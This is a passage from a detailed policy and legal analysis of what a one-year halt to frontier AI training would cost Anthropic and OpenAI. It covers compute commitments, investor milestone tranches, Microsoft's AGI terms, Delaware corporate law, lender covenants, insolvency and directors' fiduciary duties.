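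Anthropic does not publish the share of its compute that goes to training, but two figures give a range. In the first half of 2026 it spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (2026), while the whole cost of serving its customers was $2.4 billion. That leaves at least 73% for everything else. For 2025, Epoch AI, a research group, estimated $4.1 billion for training and $2.7 billion for running models, which makes training 60% of the total. The calculation below uses 70%. (Garfinkle and Kahn both describe $9.7 billion of first-half spending as compute for research. That figure is Anthropic's entire research and development budget, as R&D World reports, and it is larger than the company's whole compute bill.)

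If the halt idled all of this capacity, Anthropic would have $15.7 billion of compute for other uses. This assumes a broad halt that stops experiments as well as the training of finished models, since the 70% includes both. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* suggests that a halt to final runs alone would free less than half as much.

The calculation assumes that Anthropic would:

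- move a quarter of the idle capacity to serving customers, and earn only enough to cover the cost of the chips;
- give a quarter to safety research, which brings in no cash;
- rent out the other half, or hand it back to suppliers, for 60% of what it pays.

It also assumes that revenue over the year would be 20% lower than without the halt. This is equivalent to losing two customers that, according to Parekh, provided about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. Anthropic keeps about 85% of its revenue after the cost of serving customers (Palazzolo, *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*), so the lost margin is $46.4 billion × 0.20 × 0.85, or $7.9 billion.

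The second column of the table repeats this with newer figures, using the $70.7 billion due over the next 12 months and Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, which was running at $67.8 billion a year. It counts all of the $70.7 billion as compute, which slightly overstates the cost.

The OpenAI column requires more guesswork. OpenAI's second-quarter revenue of $6.7 billion and operating loss of $12.3 billion imply costs of $19 billion. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the same quarter, according to Parekh, which implies costs of $10.6 billion, and compute was just over half of that. The calculation assumes that compute is also half of OpenAI's costs, which comes to $38 billion a year at the second-quarter rate. It uses a training share of 60% and a margin of 50%, both lower than Anthropic's, because OpenAI has many free users.

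| Billions of dollars over one year | Anthropic, second-quarter rate | Anthropic, next 12 months | OpenAI, second-quarter rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute idled by the halt | 16 | 49 | 23 |
| Recovered from customers | −4 | −12 | −6 |
| Recovered by renting out capacity | −5 | −15 | −7 |
| Compute cost not recovered | 7 | 22 | 10 |
| Lost margin | 8 | 12 | 3 |
| **Total cost** | **15** | **34** | **13** |

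More than half of Anthropic's unrecovered compute cost is for safety research, and the company might not regard that part as a loss. The total in the first column would rise from $15 billion to $27 billion if Anthropic lost half its revenue instead of a fifth. A company losing customers that quickly would also struggle to find paying uses for its spare chips.

A halt to releases would leave few chips idle, so most of its cost would be the lost margin. A halt to research automation might leave some chips idle, because human researchers would probably not use all the capacity that AI agents had been using.

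### Who would take the spare capacity

The assumption that half the idle chips would find a new user depends on demand for compute, which is currently strong. Anthropic told investors that it had sought more capacity than its big cloud partners were willing to provide, and Rijo attributes Anthropic's third-quarter operating loss to $5 billion of short-term compute. SpaceX, which develops its own Grok models, has rented a large part of its capacity to Anthropic. When Oracle and OpenAI reportedly dropped a plan to expand a data center in Abilene, Texas, in March 2026, Bloomberg reported that Meta was considering taking the space.

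Cloud contracts often forbid customers from renting capacity to others, so Anthropic might need its suppliers' permission to do so. The amount of compute is also large. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If OpenAI offered half its research capacity for rent at once, that would be about 3% to 5% of the world's supply. Buyers could probably absorb that much at a discount.

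But renting out the chips could defeat the purpose of the pause. The customers most able to use a large block of AI chips are other AI developers, who might train the kind of model the paused company had decided not to build. The company could rent only to hospitals, banks or weather services, but it would have fewer bidders and probably get a lower price.

In a coordinated pause, rivals would not be releasing better models, so the lost margin might fall to almost nothing. But every developer would have spare chips at the same time, and the usual buyers would not want them. With neither lost margin nor rental income, the total in Anthropic's first column falls from $15 billion to $12 billion, and the second rises from $34 billion to $37 billion. Over a single year, coordination might save Anthropic little or nothing on compute. Its larger advantage is that customers would not leave permanently.

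### Ruinous, or cheaper than carrying on?

*The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a June 2026 essay, argues that compute contracts have effectively removed the option to stop. It says that "the contracts force the trajectory" and that any interruption would hit "a balance sheet with no slack".

Anthropic's accounts do not support that for a halt of one year. It held $131.9 billion of cash and short-term investments at the end of September, nearly twice its commitments for the next 12 months. Its share offering in November then raised $81.3 billion, according to Xinhua's *U.S. AI startup Anthropic floats shares on Nasdaq with record IPO* (2026). Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) shows existing shareholders selling only about 3% of the shares on offer, so nearly all of that money should go to the company. Its September holdings and its share of the proceeds total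 about $211 billion before fees, roughly six times even the $34 billion estimate.

A halt might instead save Anthropic money over a short period. Anthropic would pay for most of the idle capacity whether it trained or not. Compared with carrying on, a halt would change its cash only by the amount it recovers from the spare chips and the margin it loses on sales. In the first column, it recovers $9 billion and loses $8 billion, so it ends the year about $1 billion better off. On the larger commitments of the next 12 months, it would be more than $15 billion better off. But it would give up the next model and the growth that model might have brought.

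Anthropic would save much more if it could cancel the capacity, and the SpaceX contracts are the main opportunity to do so. They cost $3.1 billion a month, so leaving them would save about $37 billion over a full year once the notice period ended. Anthropic might be reluctant to do this for a temporary halt, because it could have trouble getting the capacity back.

A long halt is much more dangerous. Suppose Anthropic kept all its compute contracts and rented out none of the capacity, while revenue stayed at its third-quarter rate of $67.8 billion a year and non-compute costs stayed at about $31 billion. In the first year, it would spend about $34 billion more than it took in. After that, its compute commitments rise to an average of about $117 billion a year through 2030, which would increase the annual shortfall to about $80 billion. Starting with $211 billion, Anthropic would run out of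 money around the end of 2029.

That scenario is too pessimistic in some respects. Anthropic would have years to leave the SpaceX contracts, negotiate with other suppliers and cut costs, and its revenue might grow without new models as more businesses adopted Claude. The scenario could also be too optimistic, since few customers would pay today's prices in 2029 for a model from 2026 if rivals had kept developing new ones. Anthropic told investors that it must expand revenue rapidly to meet its commitments.

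Amodei has said that Anthropic allows for weak demand when it orders capacity. At a conference in December 2025, he described planning around a scenario near the 10th percentile, meaning he expected growth to be worse only about one time in ten. A reserve against weak demand would also help pay for a pause. However, Anthropic signed most of its largest contracts after he said this, and it has not published the growth rate it now plans for.

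OpenAI's position is weaker even though its estimated cost is lower. A halt would save it an estimated $10 billion or so, because it makes less profit on the sales it would lose. But it was making an operating loss at a rate of $49 billion a year, so it would still lose about $39 billion. Some of that loss is not cash, since it includes pay in shares. OpenAI announced $122 billion of new funding commitments in March 2026 but did not receive all of it at once. If a halt made investors withhold the rest or refuse to provide more, OpenAI could run short of cash long before the idle chips became unaffordable.

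## What equity and loan agreements let financiers do

Investors could cut off OpenAI's funding during a pause only if their agreements allowed it. Most of the public conditions concern a company's legal structure, its revenue, a stock market listing or the delivery of computing capacity, and a short pause would cause a company to miss few of them. No published term requires OpenAI or Anthropic to keep doing research, but the companies have kept some agreements secret and redacted parts of others.

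### Money paid in stages

Large investors often hold back part of their investment, called a milestone tranche, until the company meets a stated condition. If the company misses the condition, the investor keeps that money but usually has no grounds to sue, because the company hasn't broken a promise.

| Investor and company | Amount held back | Condition | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
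| SoftBank, OpenAI (2025) | half of $40 billion | restructuring, and an end to the cap on returns | OpenAI met it in October 2025 |
| Amazon, OpenAI (2026) | $35 billion of $50 billion | a secret milestone, or a US listing | Amazon had paid in full by early August 2026 |
| Google, Anthropic (2026) | up to $20 billion | revenue targets, and conditions in other compute agreements | Anthropic had drawn nothing by June 30, 2026 |
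| Amazon, Anthropic (2026) | up to $15 billion | capacity milestones, for $5 billion at a time | still available on June 30, 2026 |

SoftBank required OpenAI to restructure, a condition unrelated to research. The restructuring needed approval from the attorneys general of California and Delaware, and *OpenAI Reorganizes For Profit*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that a refusal would have put SoftBank's money at risk. OpenAI has already met the condition, so a pause can't breach it now. But the restructuring also removed the cap on shareholders' profits, so a pause would cost them more in lost future profit.

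Amazon's condition is less clear. While the two companies were still negotiating, Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026) relayed a report that $35 billion would depend on a listing or on artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely, AI that can match people across a wide range of intellectual work. Amazon's *Form 8-K* (2026), the notice it filed when they signed, refers to "specified milestones" and a US listing but does not mention AGI. Amazon also published the agreement, but according to GeekWire it blacked out the milestone, the definition of a serious breach and the events that would end its commitment.

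Altman told CNBC that OpenAI was "not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached". GeekWire took this as a sign that AGI was not the milestone. Altman's statement is weak evidence for that, because a payment triggered by AGI would start, not stop, when OpenAI reached it. The original report could therefore have been right about the draft and even the final terms.

This matters less now that Amazon has paid. Drecksler (2026), in *Amazon finishes paying out its $50B OpenAI investment*, reports that Amazon sent $13.7 billion in the second quarter and the other $21.3 billion after the end of June, although OpenAI had not gone public. The agreement let Amazon buy the shares early, but required it to buy all the remaining shares within five business days if the milestone was reached. Two separate payments look more like a voluntary purchase, though a milestone reached in the last days of June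 could also explain them.

The listing condition might have discouraged OpenAI from postponing its share offering. Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026) treated the offering as one of the targets OpenAI had to hit to get Amazon's money. *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says* (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026) reported that Altman postponed the listing in September, citing concerns about AI safety. This was about six weeks after news of Amazon's final payment, so the delay could no longer cost OpenAI any of Amazon's money. Safety may not have been the only reason for the delay. In June, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) had reported that Altman was considering a delay to get a higher valuation.

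Of the conditions still open, Google's revenue targets are the ones a pause is most likely to make Anthropic miss. Zinner reports that Anthropic can request the money until December 2030, and that Google can defer payment if Anthropic's revenue over the previous 12 months falls short of the targets. Anthropic says it has always exceeded the targets, but it blacked out the targets themselves.

A pause would affect a 12-month revenue total slowly. Anthropic's revenue was $4.7 billion, $11.6 billion and $17.0 billion in the first three quarters of 2026. If revenue then stayed at $17.0 billion a quarter, the 12-month total would still rise from $50.3 billion at the end of December to $68.0 billion at the end of June 2027. If a halt instead cut revenue by a fifth, to $13.6 billion a quarter, the total would peak at $57.8 billion in June and settle at $54.4 billion in September. A halt of a few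 months is therefore unlikely to make Anthropic miss Google's targets unless they rise very steeply, but a halt of several years probably would.

Amazon's remaining payments to Anthropic depend on computing capacity milestones, not on how Anthropic uses that capacity. Anthropic could halt training and still meet the milestones as long as it kept taking delivery. But if its chips sat idle, Anthropic might well ask its supplier to build more slowly, which could delay the next $5 billion.

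Together the two arrangements are worth at most $35 billion, or about a sixth of the $211 billion Anthropic had after its share offering. They would be worth less if Google used its option to buy up to $10 billion of shares alongside the offering, because that would reduce the remaining financing. Anthropic could afford a one-year halt without any of this money.

### Suppliers who are also shareholders

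Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic, own shares in it, buy its models and compete with it. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* argues that these overlapping roles could turn a pause into "a contract problem with the company's largest financial partners".

Anthropic's business partners have little formal power as shareholders to object to a pause. They mostly hold Class N stock, which carries no votes except where the law requires them, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026). Amazon had invested $18 billion by the end of June, all of it in convertible notes or nonvoting preferred stock (EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026)). The agreements also cap Amazon's ownership at 12% and Google's at 14.99%, though each company can waive its own cap.

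The cloud companies' commercial power is greater. Customers who bought Claude through their marketplaces provided 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, or about $7.8 billion. Even without a contract clause about research, a cloud company that disliked a pause could promote a rival's model or be slow to offer more chips. Forlini reports that Anthropic warned investors its suppliers might put their own needs first.

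A supplier might not want to use this power against a pause. Amazon would be hurting a company in which it owns a large stake, and it could often rent the spare chips to someone else. Amazon has also acted in the opposite direction. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, Amazon's chief executive took a report of a way around Claude's safeguards to the White House in June 2026, as did several other companies. The government then imposed restrictions that led Anthropic to suspend its two most powerful models.

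Outsiders cannot fully list who has this kind of influence. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings and found 18 relationships, but both sides named only four of them. The prospectus did not name Akamai, an internet infrastructure company to which Anthropic had committed about $11.6 billion.

### Microsoft's rights in OpenAI's work

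Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI after the recapitalization, and the agreement it signed in October 2025 made several of its rights depend on whether OpenAI had built AGI. If OpenAI declared that it had, an independent panel of experts would have to verify the claim. The companies revised the agreement in April 2026.

| Subject | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | a share of revenue until the panel verifies AGI | the same percentage through 2030, up to a total cap |
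| License to models and products | through 2032, including models built after AGI | through 2032, but no longer exclusive |
| Rights to research methods | until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | not mentioned in the announcement |
| Sale of OpenAI's products | access for software developers only through Microsoft's cloud until AGI | any cloud |

The October terms, as summarized by Microsoft (2025), gave OpenAI a financial reason to reach AGI sooner. Verification that it had done so would have ended its revenue payments to Microsoft and Microsoft's rights to its research methods. If OpenAI had paused before AGI, Microsoft would have kept both for longer, so it had little reason to use the AGI terms to push OpenAI forward.

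The April revision removed most of this. Microsoft (2026) says the payments now continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison (2026), a software developer, concluded that the AGI clause was no longer in effect, although the companies had said in February that the AGI definition and process were unchanged. Directions on Microsoft (2026), an independent analyst of the company, agreed that the revenue share no longer ends at AGI. Neither Microsoft nor OpenAI has said whether the panel still decides when Microsoft's research rights expire.

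A pause would still affect how much Microsoft receives. *OpenAI Reorganizes For Profit* reports that Microsoft gets 20% of OpenAI's revenue, or about $5.4 billion a year at OpenAI's second-quarter rate of $26.8 billion a year. A halt that cut OpenAI's revenue by a fifth would cost Microsoft about $1.1 billion a year, but OpenAI would still be paying the percentage it promised. Total payments are capped at a secret amount, and if OpenAI was on course to reach that cap before 2030, the halt might only delay the money.

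The license creates a different problem, because a pause by OpenAI would not bind Microsoft, which could continue some of the work. Under the October terms, Microsoft may pursue AGI alone or with other companies. Its research rights also include "models intended for internal deployment or research only", which seems to cover an automated AI researcher that OpenAI uses but doesn't sell.

Until AGI was declared, any model Microsoft built with OpenAI's technology to pursue AGI was subject to computing power thresholds, though Microsoft described these as much larger than the systems used to train leading models at the time. Microsoft's license to models built after AGI came "with appropriate safety guardrails", a phrase the announcement did not define. Neither announcement included a promise by OpenAI to deliver a new model by any date, but the companies have published only summaries of their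 agreements.

### When a shareholder's consent is required

A financier could have much more power if the company had promised not to stop research without the financier's consent. OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations. Under Delaware's traditional rule, the board of directors manages the company unless its charter says otherwise. For years it was unclear how far a board could give up that power in a private contract with a shareholder.

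The main case concerned the investment bank Moelis & Company. When its founder, Kenneth Moelis, took it public in 2014, he kept 96.8% of the votes and signed an agreement that required the board to get his approval for major decisions, according to InvestmentNews' *Delaware court kills pension fund's nine-year challenge to Moelis & Company control* (2026). A pension fund that owned shares sued in 2023. In February 2024 the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears most disputes about the state's corporations, ruled that much of the agreement was invalid because it took too much power from the board.

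The ruling alarmed companies and investors who had signed similar agreements. Saul Ewing's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Key Corporate Governance Ruling* explains that the judge had suggested the legislature could change the law if it wanted to allow such agreements. The legislature did so within months by adding section 122(18) to the Delaware Code. The law firm Richards, Layton & Finger (2024) writes that the main purpose was to remove the suspicion that these agreements were invalid from the start.

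Under the new section, a company can promise a current or future shareholder three kinds of thing:

- that it will not take certain actions;
- that it will take them only with someone's approval;
- that the company or its board will act, or refrain from acting, in a particular way.

The contract cannot override the company's charter or contain anything that Delaware law would forbid in a charter. The section also covers older agreements, except those already in litigation when it took effect in August 2024.

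The Moelis agreement was one of those in litigation, so the appeal went ahead under the old law. In January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the decision because the pension fund had waited too long to sue. O'Connell and Lagoumis (2026) explain that a delay in suing can save an agreement that is voidable, but not one that is void, meaning that the company had no lawful way to achieve it. The court held that the Moelis agreement was voidable. It did not decide whether the agreement's terms were valid (Debevoise, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery's Ruling in Moelis*, 2026), so section 122(18) remains the better guide for newer agreements.

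Suppose an investor's contract barred a developer from suspending frontier training for more than 30 days without the investor's approval. Before 2024, a court might have struck down that term for intruding on the board's authority. It would now probably be valid, unless it conflicted with the company's charter. If the board paused anyway, the investor could sue for damages or ask a court to enforce the term. Such a term would come closer to legally barring a pause than anything in the published compute contracts, though the board could still choose to break the contract and pay damages.

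No AI developer is publicly known to have signed a clause promising never to stop research. The evidence is clearest for Anthropic, which had to publish its main financing agreements with its prospectus. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that they include an investors' rights agreement and five financing agreements with Amazon, Broadcom and Google. Anthropic blacked out many passages, but the disclosure rules allow this only for information that is confidential and not material to investors. A promise never to stop research would be hard to describe as immaterial, so the blacked-out passages are unlikely to contain one.

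That argument is weaker for OpenAI. Its only major investment agreement that is public is the one with Amazon. Amazon filed it, and something can matter a great deal to OpenAI without being material to Amazon's shareholders. The published parts let each company ask a court to make the other carry out the deal, but the deal was to buy and sell shares. Amazon's $35 billion commitment would also have ended if a separate, secret collaboration agreement had ended.

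More ordinary terms could make it harder for smaller developers to pause. Many American venture capital firms use model documents with an optional clause that requires approval from the investors' board representative before the company changes its principal business or leaves its current one. A temporary halt at Anthropic would hardly count as leaving its business. An indefinite halt to automated research at Recursive Superintelligence might, because the company does little else. However, it has not published its investors' terms.

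### What lenders can demand

Lenders usually have more contractual control than shareholders. Their loans come with covenants, which are promises about how the borrower will behave, such as keeping a minimum amount of cash or not moving into a very different line of business. Breaking a covenant is a default even if the borrower has made every payment, and it can let the lender demand the whole loan back at once.

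A cross-default clause lets a lender demand repayment when the borrower defaults on a different loan. Suppose a company has two loans of $1 billion each, and the second has a cross-default clause. If the company breaches a covenant on the first loan, both lenders can demand their money, although the company has kept every promise it made to the second. The company may be unable to repay $2 billion at once, even if it could have repaid $1 billion.

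A training halt would not by itself breach a typical loan covenant, but it could lead to a breach later if lost revenue pushed the company's cash below a required minimum. OpenAI arranged a $4 billion credit line in October 2024 but has not published the covenants, so outsiders can't tell how close a halt would bring it to default.

Anthropic has little ordinary debt for a company of its size. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83*, puts the debt at $6.2 billion and suggests that the company has limited resources to pay interest and principal. The amount matches the old Amazon loans that Zinner describes, which carry no interest. Amazon was supposed to convert the loans into shares, but doing so would have put it above its ownership cap. Amazon can ask for repayment in cash at maturity or deduct the amount from what it owes Anthropic. Anthropic's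 cash at the end of September would have covered the debt about 21 times.

The arrangement with Broadcom could become much larger, because Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes in place of rent for the chips it leases to Anthropic. Anthropic receives no cash for the notes, and it adds the interest to the debt every quarter. The rate is 9% a year, or 13% for notes issued during a "Breach Period", so Anthropic can evidently still issue some notes during a breach. After five years, $10 billion of notes would have grown to about $15.6 billion at the lower rate and $19.0 billion at the higher one.

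This debt would make a pause more expensive. Anthropic could use the notes to defer its chip rent during the pause and protect its cash, but it would then have to repay a larger amount later, from revenue that the pause might have reduced.

### How a halt at OpenAI would reach other companies' lenders

OpenAI's suppliers have borrowed far more against the business OpenAI gives them than OpenAI has borrowed itself. How quickly a halt would affect the suppliers' lenders depends on which companies are between those lenders and OpenAI.

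Oracle, the software and cloud company, has the largest contract. It averages about $60 billion a year, more than Oracle's total revenue of $57.4 billion in its 2025 financial year. To provide the capacity, Oracle borrows money and rents data centers from other companies, which borrow too. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that banks were arranging $38 billion of loans for two sites the developer Vantage was building for Oracle.

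Developers usually put each data center in a separate company, called a special-purpose vehicle, whose only income is the rent. At the Vantage sites, the lenders depend on Oracle's rent, and Oracle depends partly on OpenAI's payments to cover it. If OpenAI stopped training but kept paying, none of these companies would miss a payment.

If OpenAI stopped paying, Oracle would still owe the rent, probably for much longer than OpenAI's contract was due to run. In December 2025 Oracle disclosed $248 billion of leases that had not yet started, nearly all for data centers and cloud capacity, with terms of 15 to 19 years. Without OpenAI's payments, Oracle would have to find other customers for the space or pay the rent from the rest of its business. That other income protects the vehicles' lenders, who would be at risk only if Oracle also failed to pay.

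CoreWeave's lenders depend more directly on OpenAI's payments. In July 2025 the company arranged a $2.6 billion loan to pay for equipment for its OpenAI contract. Lenders in this kind of deal usually take the customer's contract as security, which lets them collect the customer's payments if the borrower defaults. If OpenAI didn't pay, the borrower could quickly run out of money to repay the loan. Any cross-default clauses in CoreWeave's many other loans could then put those loans in default too, even if the customers whose payments fund them had paid on time.

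SoftBank is a shareholder in OpenAI and receives no rent from it, so it could lose money even if OpenAI paid every supplier. In February 2026 it expected to own about 13% of OpenAI after completing its latest investment. The next month it arranged a one-year loan of $40 billion, largely to fund that investment. At OpenAI's $852 billion valuation, a 13% stake is worth about $111 billion. It would lose about $12 billion if a one-year delay reduced its value by 10.7%, as in the Anthropic example.

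SoftBank could survive that loss, but it might find it harder to replace the loan, which was due in March 2027. An OpenAI listing would help, because shares are easier to sell or borrow against once they trade publicly. That may be why the June report of a possible delay "knocked SoftBank and the banks", as Dina put it. The episode suggests that a halt could affect these companies' share prices as soon as investors heard about it, long before anyone missed a payment.

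None of this lets Oracle, SoftBank or their lenders order OpenAI to resume training. They could ask for better terms, refuse to build more capacity or decline to invest again, and OpenAI is more vulnerable to this pressure than Anthropic because it is still losing money. But Oracle would have good reason to compromise. If it pushed OpenAI, its largest AI customer, into bankruptcy, it would still have the leases and might recover only a small part of what it was owed.

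### What changes at insolvency

Until a company becomes insolvent, its creditors have to rely on their contracts and on general laws such as those against fraud. The leading Delaware case is *North American Catholic Educational Programming Foundation v. Gheewalla* (2007). The foundation had agreed to sell rights to radio spectrum to Clearwire, which then ran short of money. The foundation sued directors whom Goldman Sachs had placed on Clearwire's board, arguing that they owed duties to creditors because the company was insolvent or nearly so.

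The Delaware Supreme Court has held that creditors of a company that is merely approaching insolvency cannot sue its directors for breach of fiduciary duty. Once the company is insolvent, creditors can bring a derivative suit for such a breach on the company's behalf, with any money recovered going to the company, but they still cannot sue the directors directly. Under a 2011 ruling, *CML V v. Bax*, creditors of a Delaware limited liability company generally cannot bring even a derivative suit. Many data-center vehicles take that form, so their lenders depend almost entirely on their contracts.

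A company is insolvent if it can't pay its debts as they fall due, or if its debts exceed the value of its assets and it has no reasonable prospect of recovering. Anthropic's $900 billion of compute commitments do not make it insolvent, because most of the payments are for capacity it will receive in later years. OpenAI is at greater risk of insolvency, but probably only after a long period without new investment.

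If OpenAI did become insolvent during a pause, a creditor could bring a derivative suit claiming that the board had wasted the company's value by stopping, but the suit would be hard to win. In *Quadrant v. Vertin* (2014), the Court of Chancery explained that directors of an insolvent company do not have to close it and sell everything for the creditors' benefit. They may keep running it in good faith and even take risks to increase its value. The business judgment rule, under which courts rarely second-guess honest and informed decisions, still applies.

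Creditors might not want the company to resume training. Suppose a company has $10 billion left, owes $10 billion, and could spend all its cash on a model with a 30% chance of being worth $50 billion and a 70% chance of being worth nothing. Shareholders would favor the attempt, because they would get $40 billion if it worked and have almost nothing to lose. Creditors would go from certain repayment to a 30% chance of it, so they would rather the company kept its cash, which a training halt could help it do.

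Bankruptcy would weaken the compute contracts as well. Under US law, filing for bankruptcy stops most lawsuits and debt collection, and the company can ask the court to let it abandon contracts. The supplier can then claim damages, but usually as an unsecured creditor, so it may recover only part of what it is owed. For leases of buildings and land, the law also caps the landlord's claim for future rent at the rent for one year or for 15% of the remaining term, whichever is greater, up to a maximum of three years' rent.

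A bankrupt company might have to sell its models to repay its debts, and a lender that had taken them as security could try to force a sale. The most likely buyer would be another AI developer, which could continue the research because the seller's pause pledge would not bind it.

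## Whether directors may lawfully choose to pause

Shareholders of a solvent company can sue its directors over a pause, but creditors can't. Under Delaware law, which governs OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic, the shareholders would probably lose. Delaware courts let directors stop profitable work if they inform themselves first and have no conflicting interest. Directors of a public benefit corporation have even more freedom, because they may pause to benefit people outside the company. The law protects directors equally well if they decide to continue the work.

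### How courts judge a board's decision

Directors of an ordinary corporation should seek to maximize its long-term value for its shareholders, as the Delaware judge Laster (2024) wrote in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*. But courts rarely check whether a particular decision met this standard. Under the business judgment rule, a court presumes that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed the decision would serve the company. Unless a shareholder disproves part of this or shows that the directors had a conflicting interest, the court upholds any decision with a rational purpose, even one that turned out badly.

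Directors lose this protection if they are grossly negligent, which in Delaware means close to reckless. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the state's Supreme Court ruled against directors who had approved the sale of their company at a two-hour meeting without reading the agreement or seeing a valuation study. An AI company's board would take a similar risk if it halted research after one short phone call. The board would be much safer if it first read the test results, heard from staff who wanted to continue, and saw an estimate of the cost.

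The rule can protect a company that turns down revenue partly for its neighbors' benefit. In *Shlensky v. Wrigley* (1968), a shareholder sued because the Chicago Cubs refused to install lights and play night games, though every other major-league team played them. The club's president thought that baseball was a daytime sport and that night games would harm the neighborhood. An Illinois court dismissed the suit, reasoning that a declining neighborhood could hurt the club too. The club's choice resembles a pause because it gave up income that its competitors were earning, but the ruling does not bind Delaware's courts.

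### When a board puts shareholders second

The most awkward precedent for a board that wants to pause involves craigslist, a classified-ads site that published most of its ads for free. Its two controlling shareholders, Craig Newmark and James Buckmaster, also sat on its board. eBay bought 28.4% of the company in 2004 and launched a competing site three years later. Newmark and Buckmaster responded with several measures, including a "poison pill", a plan that makes it ruinously expensive for anyone to acquire a large stake. They said they wanted to preserve craigslist's public-service culture after their deaths.

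The court canceled the plan. In *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark*, Chandler (2010) ruled that directors of a for-profit company could not use such a plan to defend a strategy of openly giving up shareholder wealth. Directors who announced that they were pausing for humanity's sake, and that shareholders would be permanently poorer, would come close to that description.

However, eBay had challenged takeover defenses, which courts review more strictly than operating decisions, and Chandler did not order craigslist to charge for more of its ads. Chandler also wrote that under the business judgment rule, the court accepts directors' rational judgments about how helping other people eventually benefits shareholders. Halting training is an operating decision, so the more lenient business judgment rule should apply.

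*Paramount v. Time* (1989) is more helpful to a board. The publisher Time was planning to merge with Warner when Paramount offered Time's shareholders $200 a share in cash. Time's directors rejected the offer and borrowed heavily to buy Warner. The Delaware Supreme Court refused to stop them. It held that choosing the time frame for a company's goals is the board's job, and that directors need not abandon a deliberate plan for a quick profit "unless there is clearly no basis to sustain the corporate strategy". The lower court had ruled the same way even though it accepted that the plan would cost shareholders money in the short run, according to The Lipton Archive's *Common Stock Mergers Still Live* (1989).

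The comparison with a pause is imperfect, because Time's board was defending an existing plan and a board that paused would be interrupting one. But if directors choose the time frame, they can also decide that the company has been moving too fast, and a fall in the share price would not by itself prove them wrong.

### Defending a pause as good for shareholders

An ordinary corporation's board could defend a pause by pointing to the risk of an accident that might bring lawsuits, drive away customers or lead the government to shut the company down. Suppose a company would be worth $500 billion if it halted automated research for a year, $600 billion if it carried on without an accident, and nothing if it carried on and had one. If the chance of an accident is 20%, carrying on is worth 0.8 × $600 billion, or $480 billion, so halting is better even for shareholders who care only about money.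 At a 10% chance, carrying on is worth $540 billion and halting is worse. The break-even chance is about 17%.

Nobody can measure such a risk precisely, so the business judgment rule would probably protect a board that honestly estimated it at 20% after hearing from its safety staff. A court would not try to work out whether 20% was the right figure.

The legal difficulty appears when the chance of the accident is 10%. Suppose the accident would also cost people outside the company $5 trillion. The expected harm to them is $500 billion, far more than the $40 billion shareholders can expect to gain from carrying on. But shareholders can lose no more than the value of their shares, so most of that harm falls on other people. Economists call harm of this kind, such as pollution, an externality.

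*McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* concerned whether directors have a duty to avoid such harms. A Meta shareholder argued that most investors own shares in many companies, so Meta's directors should not raise its profits by damaging the wider economy. Laster dismissed the suit because directors owe their duties to shareholders only as investors in the company those directors run. An ordinary corporation's board therefore has no duty to shareholders to count the whole $500 billion.

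Scholars disagree about whether directors may help others at shareholders' long-term expense. Miller (2023), in *Delaware Law Requires Directors to Manage the Corporation*, argues that the Delaware Supreme Court settled long ago that they may not. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024) takes the opposite view, that boards may reduce the harm their companies do to outsiders but don't have to. A paper from the law firm Wilson Sonsini goes further and argues that neither statute nor precedent firmly establishes a duty to maximize shareholders' wealth.

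Miller's view is closer to how Delaware judges currently describe the duty. On that view, a board would likely breach its duty if it recorded the 10% estimate, agreed that shareholders would do better if the company continued, and paused anyway. Few boards would write that down, and most could honestly find some long-term benefit to the company, so the disagreement matters mainly for directors who insist on giving a purely altruistic reason.

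Obeying the law is an even safer reason to pause, because directors may not knowingly break it for profit. California's SB 53 requires developers of the largest models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. They must also summarize for the state the risks of using models internally. Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* interprets internal use to include experiments with self-improving AI. If a company's published framework required a halt, its directors could say they had no lawful alternative. OpenAI's framework under this law mostly concerns release, so the argument would support halting a release better than halting research automation.

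### What the public benefit form adds

Section 365(a) of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires a PBC's directors to balance shareholders' returns, the interests of the people the company affects, and its stated public benefit. Directors therefore do not need to find a benefit to shareholders in every decision.

In the example above, a PBC's board could count the full $500 billion of expected harm to outsiders and pause at a 10% chance of an accident. It could even pause at 2%, where carrying on is worth $588 billion to shareholders, $88 billion more than halting, but the expected harm to outsiders is $100 billion. The statute does not set how much weight each interest should get, so another board could carry on given the same figures.

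Section 365(b) treats directors as having met their duties to the company and its shareholders, whether they pause or continue, if their decision is "informed and disinterested" and at least some people of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026) describes this as a business judgment rule written into the statute.

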